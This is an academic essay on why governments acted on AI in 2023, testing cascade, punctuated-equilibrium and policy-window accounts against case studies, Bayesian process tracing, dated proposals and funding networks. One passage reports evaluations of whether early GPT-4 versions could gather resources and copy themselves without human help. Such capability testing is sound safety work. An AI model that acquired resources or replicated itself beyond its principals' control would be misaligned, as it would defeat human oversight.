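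Jones and colleagues looked for it in more than 300,000 American observations, including elections, share prices, news stories, hearings, laws and budgets. Every series had a kurtosis above 3. The average was 6.4 for elections, markets and news, almost 23 for the stages of policymaking, and over 72 for budgets. Within policymaking the order was less tidy. Besides kurtosis, they estimated how steeply the number of cases falls as increases get larger, where a smaller figure means a longer tail:

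| Yearly change in the number of | Kurtosis | Steepness of the tail |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* stories | 10.2 | 0.885 |
| Senate hearings | 28.4 | 0.647 |
| House hearings | 29.3 | 0.575 |
| Executive orders | 9.8 | 0.507 |
| Statutes | 23.8 | 0.448 |

Ranking the institutions by steepness gives the order that friction would suggest. News coverage changes direction most easily, followed by hearings, then executive orders, which still require some agreement among agencies, and finally statutes, which need both houses and the president. On kurtosis, however, executive orders look like news coverage, and hearings are more punctuated than statutes. Jones and colleagues trust the steepness figures more because a few extreme values can distort kurtosis, and they had already removed changes of more than 1,000% for that reason. Their statistical argument is fair, but the two measures still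 disagree about hearings, orders and statutes, which is the comparison that matters for 2023. Many later researchers have used L-kurtosis, a version less sensitive to extremes, and Workman and Thomas (2024) report that scholars are again debating which measure is best.

The evidence from budgets is firmer. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones et al., 2009) compared budgets in seven countries in Europe and North America and found that changes follow a power function, a curve on which large changes become rarer at a constant rate. If a change twice as big is a quarter as common, one four times as big is a sixteenth as common. A bell curve would have almost no very large changes. Increases were more punctuated than cuts in most of the countries, and local governments' budgets were less punctuated than national ones. Differences between countries corresponded to their formal institutions.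 Britain, where a government with a majority in the House of Commons faces few vetoes, had significantly less punctuated budgets than the United States or Belgium.

These findings do not apply directly to other kinds of decision. In the American data, only budgets followed a power function. Hearings, orders and statutes better fitted an exponential curve, which has thinner tails. Jones and colleagues took this to mean that the institutions behind these decisions adapt to new information more readily than budget-makers do.

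### One jump is not a distribution

A pattern across thousands of changes doesn't explain why any one of them happened. Even a bell curve has a few large values, so a single jump is also compatible with incrementalism. The record of AI policy is too short to provide a useful distribution of its own, and percentage changes are misleading when the starting point is near zero. For example, a committee that goes from one hearing to five has increased its activity by 400%.

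The theory also implies that jumps will occur, but not when they will occur or what the new policy will contain. Jones and Baumgartner add that the threshold varies with how crowded the agenda is and how many people have mobilised, so officials may respond to a signal they ignored the year before. This is plausible, but it allows a researcher to explain any delay afterwards by saying that the threshold must have been higher, much as a follower of Kingdon can say that a stream was not ready.

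Defenders reply by comparing the theory to the study of earthquakes. Friction holds the plates of the earth's crust together while pressure builds, and then they slip. Geologists cannot predict a particular earthquake, but they know how often earthquakes of each size occur, and nobody thinks their theory is empty. Punctuated equilibrium likewise made a testable prediction, that budget changes would not follow a bell curve, and they did not. Its claim that more friction means more punctuation could also have proved false.

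The reply successfully defends the theory as a description of whole governments, but does little to support it as an explanation of a single case. Jones and colleagues also concede that bandwagons and fads can produce fat tails, because people who copy one another all move at the same time. They could not separate this imitation from friction in their data, so the shape of the curve does not show which of the two mechanisms was at work. The explanation of 2023 therefore has to rely on the mechanism in the 1993 book, in which images and venues change one another in a sequence that can be checked against dated records.

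### Policy bubbles

Positive feedback sometimes pushes investment in a policy beyond what its results justify, and keeps it there. In *Policy Bubbles*, Jones, Thomas and Wolfe (2014) call this long-term overinvestment a policy bubble, by analogy with a bubble in house prices. They examine three likely cases: crime policy, school reform through charter schools and private education vouchers, and the contracting-out of public services. They argue that policy bubbles and economic bubbles begin in similar ways but develop differently because different institutions filter them.

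Maor (2014), in *Policy bubbles*, suggests that a bubble can grow through overconfidence among policymakers and the public, or through herding and emotional contagion, as people pick up one another's enthusiasm or fear. According to *Towards a theory of policy bubbles*, a bubble differs from an ordinary overreaction because it sustains itself, so the overinvestment lasts a long time.

Part of the reason may be that a policy has no market price that can collapse. Once a government has built prisons or signed contracts, the people who work in the prisons or profit from the contracts have a reason to defend the spending. Consistent with this, Jones and colleagues found in 2003 that governments rush into new activities but withdraw from old ones more cautiously, and suggested that affected interests may slow the withdrawal.

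It is hard to say how much investment would have been right. Someone who thinks crime was a grave problem may see a justified response, while someone else sees a policy bubble. The disagreement is worse for AI because the most feared harms had not happened. Duration is easier to check. An executive order that lasted less than fifteen months can hardly count as a bubble by itself, but the institutions that governments created in the same period might.

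### What should have happened in 2023

If Baumgartner and Jones are right about 2023, the policy image of AI should have become more negative before the main decisions. The evidence would be the monthly tone of news coverage and officials' statements, and one senator's talk of a "nightmare" is not enough. An old worry that suddenly gained importance would also fit the theory very well, and Altman's old remark about superhuman machines is a small example.

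If punctuated equilibrium explains the jump, new venues, meaning bodies that had played little part in AI policy, should then have taken it up, and each one's activity should have helped to bring in the next. Advocates may have sought these bodies out. If so, there should be letters, meetings or testimony from before the bodies acted.

It is less clear that AI policy had a monopoly to break. Nuclear power had a commission and a committee whose members defended it. If technology companies and friendly officials similarly controlled AI policy while promoting an image of AI as innovation, 2023 may have been a classic punctuation. If Western governments instead had very little policy on dangerous AI, they were entering a new field. Jones and colleagues found large jumps in new fields too, but in that case a closed group's loss of control would not help explain what happened in 2023.

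Friction should have affected the size of the responses. The institutions with the most friction make the largest jumps over decades, but over a few months they will most likely do nothing, like the third institution in the table up to year 7. So in 2023 there should have been more action where friction was lower, with hearings before laws and an executive order before a statute. A British prime minister can call a summit without a vote in Parliament, but each country invited can refuse to sign the result, which should push the text towards commitments that require little of anyone.

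Evidence that Congress held hearings more easily than it passed laws would be weak support for punctuated equilibrium, because almost everyone would expect that, and the hypothesis about vetoes that Herweg and her co-authors added to Kingdon's account predicts it too. The feedback between image and venue is more distinctive. If the records show that officials in the White House and Downing Street had settled on their plans before the coverage turned, and that neither group paid attention to the other or to the Senate, then there was no feedback, and Baumgartner and Jones's mechanism did not produce the events of 2023.

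## How would a cascade produce the same events, and what evidence would tell the accounts apart?

Baumgartner and Jones's figures could not separate institutional friction from imitation, which cascade models describe. In a cascade account, governments acted in 2023 because the belief that AI was dangerous spread from person to person, and each new believer made it easier or safer for the next one to join. This does not require a proposal to be waiting, as the policy windows account does, or a closed group to lose control of the subject, as punctuated equilibrium does.

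### Following the people ahead

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes a queue of people who each choose between two actions. One action is right for everybody, and at the start both are equally likely to be the right one. Each person has a private signal, a piece of evidence that points to the right action more often than not. Each can also see what the people ahead chose, but not their signals. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

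Suppose each person chooses whether to raise the alarm about AI or stay calm, and signals are 70% accurate, a figure used only for illustration. The first person has only their own signal and follows it. The second can infer that signal from the first person's choice. If the second person's own signal agrees, they follow it, but if it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and the second person tosses a coin.

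The third person sees two people raise the alarm, but has a signal that points to calm. That signal cancels the first person's, so only the second person's choice is left to consider:

- If alarm is right, the second person would have joined the first with a probability of 0.7 + (0.3 ÷ 2) = 0.85.
- If calm is right, the second person would have joined with a probability of 0.3 + (0.7 ÷ 2) = 0.65.

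The odds are therefore 0.85 to 0.65 in favour of alarm, a probability of about 57%. The third person raises the alarm even though their own evidence points the other way, and would also have raised it if their evidence had agreed. The fourth person so learns nothing from the third's choice and is in the same position as the third, as is everyone after them. This is an informational cascade, in which people make the same choice whatever their private evidence.

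Cascades start quickly. If each person's signal is correct with probability p, the first two people start a correct cascade with probability p(p + 1)/2 and a wrong one with probability (2 − p)(1 − p)/2. When p is 0.7, these probabilities are 59.5% and 19.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases, the first two people choose differently, their choices cancel out, and the next two people are in the same position as the first two. The chance that no cascade has started after ten people is 0.21⁵, or about 0.04%.

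In the long run, about 75% of these cascades are right. One person with one signal would be right 70% of the time, so a queue of thousands does only slightly better than its first member. If eleven people had shared their signals and gone with the majority, they would have been right about 92% of the time.

A wrong cascade is also easy to break. The thousandth person to join adds no information, so the case for alarm is no stronger than it was after the first two choices. If someone then publishes evidence for calm as strong as a single 70% signal, anyone whose private signal also points to calm will act on it, and the cascade ends. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this fragility and use it to explain why fashions can reverse with little apparent cause.

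People sometimes behave this way outside the model. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews thirty years of research, including an experiment in which professional traders at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's wrong choices instead of their own signals. It also reports that patients waiting for transplants have refused good kidneys because patients earlier in the queue had refused them.

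Unlike the people queuing in the model, senators can ask one another and experts for the reasons behind an opinion. The open statement on extinction in May 2023 was unusually close to the model, because it consisted of one sentence and a list of names. Readers could see who had signed it but not what had convinced them. Some signatories, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, knew far more about AI than most readers, and in the model a well-informed person can ignore the crowd. Someone with an 80% signal for calm would stay calm even after the first two people had raised the alarm. An expert's decision to join can therefore add new information. It is still hard to know how many of the other signatories had examined the evidence and how many had trusted Hinton.

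### Saying what is safe to say

In an informational cascade, people believe what they say. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, also describes reputational cascades, in which people voice the view that seems dominant because they want approval or fear censure, whether or not they believe it. Each person who speaks up adds to the pressure on those who haven't.

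Kuran and Sunstein cite an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, who asked people in groups to say which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The answer was obvious, but Asch had told all but one member of the group to give the same wrong answer. By their account, a third of his subjects went along with the group, and fewer than 1% did so when one of the instructed members disagreed with the others.

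The result of a cascade may depend little on what people think, as an invented example shows. Ten officials are all privately unsure about AI. The first will voice concern even if nobody else has, the second once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth. The first speaks, which prompts the second, and soon all ten have spoken. Another office is identical except that the second official waits for two others instead of one. There the first official speaks and nobody follows. A journalist would report a consensus in the first office and one official voicing concern in the other, although both groups hold the same opinions.

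Officials can also speak out before there is any pressure on them. Kuran and Sunstein call this reputational insurance. An official who thinks a chemical spill is harmless may still express concern, in case the public later decides it was dangerous and looks for someone to blame. In 2023, a senator could get this insurance by spending only an afternoon at a hearing on AI. Senators who dismissed the subject risked looking very foolish if a disaster followed.

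Social pressure can hide alarm as well as produce it. Before 2023, a researcher or civil servant who talked about human extinction from AI risked ridicule, and the organisers of the May statement said they wanted to make such concerns easier to voice. If many people had been privately worried for years, the sudden change in 2023 came partly from people saying what they already believed. Kuran and Sunstein would still call this a cascade, since each person who spoke made it safer for the next, and they list the fall of communism among their examples. But the belief would have existed before the cascade, so repetition would not have created it.

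### Availability, and the people who supply it

An availability cascade combines both kinds with the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, gives the example of earthquake insurance, which more people carry after an earthquake and then gradually give up as their memories fade. When people repeat a claim about a risk, whether from conviction or caution, they make examples of the risk easier to recall. The risk then seems more likely, so more people talk about it.

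Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately start a cascade availability entrepreneurs. They may be activists, companies, journalists or officials, and their motives may be selfish or generous. Kingdon's policy entrepreneur promotes a solution, whereas an availability entrepreneur only has to keep a problem in people's minds. The Center for AI Safety acted as an availability entrepreneur when it published the extinction statement, which named no policy. The Future of Life Institute acted as both kinds of entrepreneur when it published its pause letter.

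The heuristic doesn't fit AI well, because nobody could remember an AI catastrophe. In 2023 people had an impressive chatbot and a frightening description of what its successors might do. Sunstein argues in later work that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and neglect how probable it is, so they may demand action against a very unlikely danger. This could apply to AI, since the feared outcome was extinction. But Sunstein makes an exception for dangers to which nobody can assign a probability, where he thinks it may be sensible to concentrate on the worst case. Many people would put AI in that group.

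According to Kuran and Sunstein, there is no cascade when an event makes millions of people notice a risk at the same moment and independently, because nobody is reacting to anybody else. Their reactions may well still produce a law. This distinction matters for 2023 because each of ChatGPT's millions of users could form an impression by typing a question. A senator who became uneasy after using the program was acting on a private signal.

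### Love Canal

Kuran and Sunstein's main case is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in New York State where Hooker Chemical put more than 21,000 tons of waste between 1942 and 1953. The company covered the waste with dirt and sold the land to the Niagara Falls school board for a dollar. A school and over 200 houses were later built in the area. The canal overflowed in 1976 after several wet years, and local newspapers began to report residents' fears. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in basements near the site. Early in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed the finding but reported that the contamination was not threatening.

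That June the newspaper stories alarmed Lois Gibbs, a housewife who lived nearby. She took a petition door to door and became president of the homeowners' association. In August the state health commissioner, Robert Whalen, declared an emergency and sought to move pregnant women and children under two out of the area temporarily. Other residents asked why they should stay. Governor Hugh Carey, in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families, and President Carter also declared an emergency.

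Within days some scientists were warning that the danger had been exaggerated, but by then it was hard to say so. Residents shouted at Carey that he was killing their children, and people who questioned the alarm were accused of taking part in a cover-up. In 1980 someone leaked a study that other scientists had not yet reviewed. It reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page. Residents then held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered another 700 families relocated. Later that year Congress passed the law known as Superfund, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion.

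According to Kuran and Sunstein, later studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents, and the EPA found no evidence of contamination in 6,000 samples of soil, air and water. They conclude that Congress could have saved more lives by spending the money on other risks, such as poor diet.

The case is less clear because the EPA was already drafting an ambitious law on contaminated sites before the publicity of 1978. Kuran and Sunstein mention this but reply that publicity about Love Canal was crucial to getting the law passed, and they may well be right. But a follower of Kingdon would describe the same facts as a solution that specialists had prepared, a problem that made it urgent, and politicians who needed to respond before an election. A researcher who looked only at the alarm and the law would miss the agency's draft.

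The evidence for reputational pressure at Love Canal is weaker than the evidence for publicity. Kuran and Sunstein say officials "plainly" concealed what they knew and preferred, but their account quotes no official's private doubts. Governor Carey's conduct fits their description, but he could have acted the same way because he believed the frightening reports, or because he didn't know what to believe and thought it prudent to move people.

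### Alar

Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, was about 1% UDMH, a carcinogen. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, used preliminary results from a rodent study to estimate that about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer. The television programme *60 Minutes* reported the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. One caller asked whether it was safe to pour apple juice down the drain, schools stopped serving apples, and the actress Meryl Streep founded a campaign group.

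The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000, a sixtieth of the NRDC's figure. Demand for apples had collapsed by the time the EPA issued its first correction. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months, and the manufacturer stopped selling Alar in the United States before the end of the year.

The NRDC case is better evidence of a planned campaign than Love Canal, because the NRDC's aims are on record. It planned to repeat the message through so many media outlets that ordinary consumers could not avoid it, until the story had "a life of its own". A similar plan from 2023 would be good evidence that somebody had tried to start a cascade. Showing that the attempt worked would take more evidence, since most campaigns presumably fail.

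Alar is less clearly a case of government action. The manufacturer withdrew the product, apparently to avoid the cost of a legal fight, and the EPA only announced that it would seek changes to make future bans easier. The science is also disputed. Kuran and Sunstein cite a United Nations panel that thought even the EPA's last figure was too high, but they acknowledge that David Rall and Philip Landrigan maintained that the alarm over Alar had a solid scientific basis. The growers sued *60 Minutes* and lost because they couldn't prove that the programme's statements were false.

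### Was the alarm a mistake?

Kuran and Sunstein say they chose their cases because the data "nicely illustrate" regulation that a cascade produced without sound evidence. This is a fair way to choose illustrations, but such cases can't show how often cascades lead to bad policy. Kuran and Sunstein add that a reader who finds the science adequate in one case disputes only that example, not the general argument.

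Wilson and Fuchs (2009), in *Publicity, Pressure, and Environmental Legislation*, disagree with them about the results, arguing that availability campaigns do more good than harm. They count as successes Superfund, the ban on the pesticide DDT, and the Oil Pollution Act that followed the *Exxon Valdez* spill. In their view, Congress is prone to stagnation, and public pressure is often the only thing that gets a necessary law past partisan resistance. They also think it is reasonable to judge a danger by the examples that come to mind when no better data exist, and that legislators who waited for scientific certainty might wait forever.

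Both pairs of writers accept that campaigns can move Congress. They disagree about whether Congress then did something worthwhile, which depends on the facts about toxic waste. With AI, too, how the alarm spread is a separate question from whether it was justified. In the queue with 70% signals, three cascades in four are right, so someone could show that the alarm of 2023 spread by imitation and still not know whether AI is dangerous. Critics at the time tended to treat the two questions as one. In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, Grady called the worries about generative AI exaggerated and advised governments to hold off on new laws until the "hysteria" had passed.

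Grady's advice assumes that the alarm would pass, but the cascade literature is divided on whether it would. A purely informational cascade is fragile, for the reasons above. But Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that when people conform because they fear sanctions, conformity becomes more robust the longer it lasts. The alarm over Love Canal lasted for years. In 1987 the EPA found that Americans still ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems, and Congress went on paying for the clean-up. Concern that faded quickly would therefore be evidence for an informational cascade and against one sustained by fear of sanctions. Laws are harder to interpret, because a statute stays in force after the belief behind it has gone.

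### Three accounts of one case

All three mechanisms could have operated together in the Love Canal case. The agency's draft belongs to Kingdon's policy stream, and the cascade fed his problem stream. In punctuated equilibrium, positive feedback includes journalists and committees copying one another, and the image of waste dumps changed as more journalists and committees took an interest.

When a government takes up an issue, somebody has to get officials to pay attention, somebody has to supply the contents of a policy, and the rules of the venue affect what policy comes out and how long it survives. Different mechanisms may have been responsible for each of these parts in 2023, so it makes little sense to accept one of the three accounts and reject the other two. The accounts can still conflict over any single part, and the table shows where they do.

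| | Multiple streams | Punctuated equilibrium | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Order of events** | Proposals come first, then a recognised problem, then an entrepreneur who joins them | The policy image turns negative, new venues take up the issue, and their activity brings in others | A few visible people speak, others follow at different times, and officials join after seeing them |
| **Origin of the contents** | Specific proposals from before the alarm | No firm prediction, though new venues should bring different priorities | Whatever answers the loudest demand, often improvised or taken from the campaign itself |
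| **Officials' private reasons** | They think the proposal addresses a problem and see a political advantage in it | They now give weight to a side of the issue that they used to ignore | They trust other people's judgement, or fear the cost of seeming unconcerned |
| **Variation between venues** | More action where entrepreneurs have access and politics is favourable | More action in the short run where there is less institutional friction | More action where officials depend most on public approval |
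| **Durability** | Depends on what officials adopted before the window closed | A new arrangement that its members defend | Short if people were only following others' judgement, longer if dissent stays costly |

The cascade account differs most from the other two over officials' private reasons, which are also the hardest thing to find out. Kuran and Sunstein's proposal to better insulate civil servants from public demands offers an indirect test based on venue, since it implies that insulated officials are less likely to join a cascade. If career officials were worried about AI before politicians were, a cascade that began in the press could not explain their concern.

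### Process tracing

A researcher can't rerun 2023 without ChatGPT, and there are too few similar cases for statistics. The usual method is process tracing, which tests explanations of a single case by checking dated evidence for each step they imply. As James Mahoney describes it, the analyst combines general knowledge with particular observations to establish that one event happened, that another followed, and that the first caused the second. Most accounts of 2023 fall short in showing that the first caused the second. Collier (2011), in *Understanding process tracing*, complains that scholars often invoke the method without understanding it well or applying it rigorously.

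Political scientists classify evidence by how it would affect an explanation. An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain plausible, but passing proves little. For example, if an official learned to worry about AI from other people's alarm, the official must have known of that alarm first. A 2021 memo in which the official had already set out the same worries would rule this explanation out. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, while failing does little to weaken it. A message from the summer of 2023 in which an adviser privately dismissed the risk but told a minister to sound concerned would be a smoking gun for a reputational cascade. Few people write such things down, so the absence of such a message would mean little. Evidence that only slightly strengthens or weakens an explanation is called a straw in the wind, and the rare evidence that confirms one explanation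 and eliminates its rivals is called doubly decisive.

These labels mark points on a scale, and some researchers prefer to use numbers. In *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) treat a probability as the degree of belief that is rational given limited information, and explain how to apply Bayes' rule to documents and interviews. For two rival explanations, H₁ and H₂, and a piece of evidence E, the rule is:

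odds after seeing E = odds before × P(E given H₁) ÷ P(E given H₂)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the evidence is if one explanation is true than if the other is. The two explanations must not both be able to be true. For the reasons above, "Kingdon was right" and "there was a cascade" can both be true, so we need narrower hypotheses. H₁ could be that officials took a particular reporting rule from a proposal that existed before ChatGPT, and H₂ that they or their advisers devised it in 2023 because they felt pressure to do something.

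Suppose a researcher searches for a paper published before 30 November 2022 that contains the same rule, and finds one. The numbers here are illustrative. If H₁ is true, the probability of finding such a paper might be 0.8 rather than 1, because some proposals circulate only in private. If H₂ is true, it might be 0.2 rather than 0, because somebody could have published the same idea without any official having read it. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. A person who began with even odds should now think H₁ four times as likely as H₂, a probability of 80%. A sceptic who began at 4 to 1 against H₁ would move to even odds.

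A failed search is also evidence, because the probability of finding nothing is 0.2 under H₁ and 0.8 under H₂. The likelihood ratio is then one quarter, so a person who began with even odds ends up giving H₁ a probability of 20%.

The result depends heavily on the chance of finding an old paper under H₂. If the rule was so obvious that any competent specialist would have suggested it, that chance might be 0.6, which lowers the ratio to about 1.3 and the probability to 57%. This is why an early call for "testing" is such weak evidence. Multiplying by 4 for every old paper would also overstate the evidence if one group of colleagues wrote them all, because the second paper would add little to the first.

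Nobody can measure these probabilities, and two careful researchers may choose different ones, but writing them down shows where the researchers disagree. For example, a critic can accept the document and the arithmetic and dispute only the probability of 0.2.

### Evidence that fits everything

Much of what people say about 2023 has a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning it is about equally probable under all three accounts. The clearest example is that alarm came before action. Techdirt's *2023*, a commentary on that year's "AI panic", says that talk of extinction became prominent and extreme proposals for regulation followed. That may be true, but all three accounts predict that order. If each gives it a probability of 0.95, observing it doesn't favor any of them.

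More exact dates can sometimes rule out a particular trigger. On 30 May 2023, the day of the extinction statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan noted in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that 10 Downing Street had already invoked the risk and that a White House document on AI strategy had mentioned it. The statement therefore can't have introduced the idea to either government. But a cascade could have begun earlier, or advisers could have carried the idea into government by themselves.

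Evidence that advocates were active doesn't distinguish the accounts either, because all three include them. Advocates promote solutions in Kingdon's account, look for friendlier venues in Baumgartner and Jones's, and publicise dangers in Kuran and Sunstein's. Researchers would need to establish which of these things advocates did and whether an official acted differently as a result. Officials' public speeches are weak evidence of their reasons, since a convinced minister and a frightened one would say much the same thing. Testimony and press releases can date a change in what people were willing to say, but private papers and interviews are better evidence of why they said it.

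Opinion polls have a similar weakness. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the extinction statement when YouGov put its wording to them in July 2023, two months after it had been in the news. Some may have tried a chatbot and drawn their own conclusions, some may have trusted the scientists who signed, and others may have thought that agreeing was the responsible answer, but the poll doesn't show how many agreed for each reason.

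## Which proposals and organisations were ready before attention arrived?

Dated policy documents give mixed support to Kingdon's expectation that the solutions were older than the alarm. Specialists had been writing for years about red-teaming, risk management and measuring computing power, but most plans to require licences or impose legal duties for the most powerful models date from April 2023 or later. The organisations that could take such plans to officials were largely in place by 2022.

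### Before ChatGPT

In February 2018 Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors from universities, OpenAI and civil-society groups published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They mainly recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, and that researchers consider how others might misuse their work. They also listed subjects for further study, including red-teaming and "central access licensing", in which a company lets customers use a system on the company's servers under terms that forbid misuse. This differs from the licences Altman suggested to the Senate in 2023, so a search of old documents for "licensing" would produce a false match.

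*An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), by the lawyer Andrew Tutt, is a closer match. It proposed a federal agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until their makers had shown them to be safe, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. Tutt sorted algorithms by how well people could predict and explain them, whereas the drafters of 2023 relied on the amount of computation.

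Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners mostly worried that the United States would fall behind China. They wanted federal spending on non-defence AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026. They also asked agencies to test AI systems more thoroughly and NIST to supply the standards and tools. Testing was therefore a familiar idea in Washington well before the alarm about AI in 2023, although the commissioners had proposed it mainly with competition with China in mind.

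NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, but it belongs in this early group because Congress had ordered it in the National AI Initiative Act and NIST had released drafts in March and August 2022. The framework is voluntary and organises its advice on managing AI risks under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage.

Eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Its five principles cover safe and effective systems, discrimination, privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. Under the first principle, developers should test a system before deployment and let independent evaluators examine it. The Blueprint was not binding, and it was aimed mainly at software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit.

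The early work on computing power is closer to what Biden later ordered. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Brundage and another large group of co-authors, recommended red-teaming exercises and outside audits. It also proposed that at least one laboratory measure the computing power used in a project in great detail and report whether others could do the same. This measurement would have been voluntary, with no threshold and no report to the government. In August 2021 Jess Whittlestone, a Cambridge researcher, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went further and proposed that governments monitor the capabilities of AI systems.

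In October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the Commerce Department had also restricted exports to China of chips above numerical performance thresholds. The rule governed chip sales rather than model training, but it gave officials practice in using computing hardware as the point of control.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, received $50,532 from Open Philanthropy for a "Compute Strategy Workshop". Open Philanthropy's list of grants to the *Centre for the Governance of AI* gives no date for the grant. *Grant 1glPLQ94nA*, a record on the aggregator Longterm Wiki, dates it to September 2022, but the site's checkers marked the record unverifiable. If the date is right, specialists in chip design, large-model infrastructure and governance had funding to meet and discuss compute two months before ChatGPT came out. Notes from the workshop would be very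 useful for tracing the compute threshold.

### Spring and summer 2023

On 17 April 2023, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran AI governance grants at the funder Open Philanthropy, published twelve "tentative ideas" for American policy. They included licences for frontier models and large computing clusters, compulsory testing, and accident reporting. He recalled writing, about two years earlier, that it was hard to know which policy goals would clearly help. This fits poorly with Kingdon's account, in which proposals are developed before attention arrives, because Muehlhauser was among the best-placed people in the field and had not settled on policies to promote in 2021.

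Two days later Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that does much of its work for the government, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a network of policy groups. That October, Politico reported on the email in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Alstott wanted Congress to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems, and said he had already shared the proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that the proposal was not a RAND report and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. A RAND spokesman confirmed the contents of the email and said the document was not yet final.

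Alstott wrote the email twenty weeks after ChatGPT's release and 27 days before Altman suggested licences to the Senate. Unless an earlier version turns up, the draft is poor evidence that a solution was ready before attention to AI rose. But it is good evidence that particular people took specific proposals to officials before the hearing, which is another step in Kingdon's account. The number of staff comes from Alstott himself, and Politico did not connect his draft to any senator's bill.

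Model evaluations developed in a similar order, with the practice starting slightly before politicians became alarmed and the best-known argument for making it routine appearing slightly after. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let a small non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, test whether early versions could gather resources and copy themselves without human help. OpenAI described these tests in March 2023. Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and his co-authors published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a general case for such tests, on 24 May, eight days after the Senate hearing.

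In July Markus Anderljung of GovAI published *Frontier AI Regulation* with Joslyn Barnhart and many other co-authors, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed processes for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements to let regulators see what developers were doing, and ways to enforce the standards, possibly including licences. It is the most complete statement of the programme, but it appeared two months after the hearing.

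| Instrument | Earlier form, before ChatGPT | More specific form, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | NIST's drafts, March and August 2022 | NIST's final framework, January |
| Red-teaming and audits | Recommended to laboratories, 2020 | Part of the companies' promises to the White House, July |
| Measuring computation | Voluntary measurement by a laboratory, 2020 | Tracking and licensing of large clusters, April |
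| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Government monitoring of capabilities, 2021 | Shevlane and colleagues, May |
| Licences | Tutt's agency for algorithms, 2017 | Muehlhauser and Alstott, April |

Each of the five instruments drew on earlier work, which fits Kingdon's view that specialists recombine familiar elements. But only NIST's framework was nearly finished before November 2022, and it was the least demanding.

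### The money and the people

Several of these authors depended on an advocacy network of funders, think tanks, fellowships and contacts that produces proposals and takes them to officials. Its largest funder was Open Philanthropy, which got most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, lists many of the same grants. Open Philanthropy is close to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Many people in the movement think advanced AI could cause human extinction.

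In January 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It explained in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that its staff expected "demands for government action" to become more frequent if AI kept progressing quickly, and wanted officials to have good advice by then. Open Philanthropy was preparing for something very like a policy window. CSET planned to brief policymakers and train people for government posts.

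It was preparing people more than proposals, however. The same staff worried that regulation "could be premature and might be harmful at this time", and that CSET might draw attention to AI too early. Two more grants in 2021 brought the total to about $102 million. (CSET gives a slightly different sum for 2021, but also puts its total funding above $100 million.)

Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had run the intelligence agencies' research organisation and sat on the National Security Commission on AI. He later worked on technology policy in Biden's White House and then became head of RAND, which contributed to the executive order. His career shows how a few people could connect a commission, a think tank and the White House without any formal arrangement between the institutions.

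The fellowship that became the Horizon Institute for Public Service also predates ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy advertised for people to work on AI and biotechnology in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, starting in early or mid-2022. Its grant page for the 2022 fellowship names 15 fellows and gives a total cost of $2.87 million. Ten fellows went to think tanks and other non-profits and five to government, including one to Senator Martin Heinrich's office and one to a Senate Commerce subcommittee. By October 2023, according to Politico, each of the three senators closest to Schumer on AI legislation (Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young) had a Horizon fellow, although Young's worked mainly on biosecurity. Blumenthal also had one, who had come directly from OpenAI. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay these fellows' salaries.

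The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, received $5.16 million in November 2022, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*. It received another $4.03 million in April 2023. In *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*, Good Ventures describes the organisation's work as research, field-building and advocacy.

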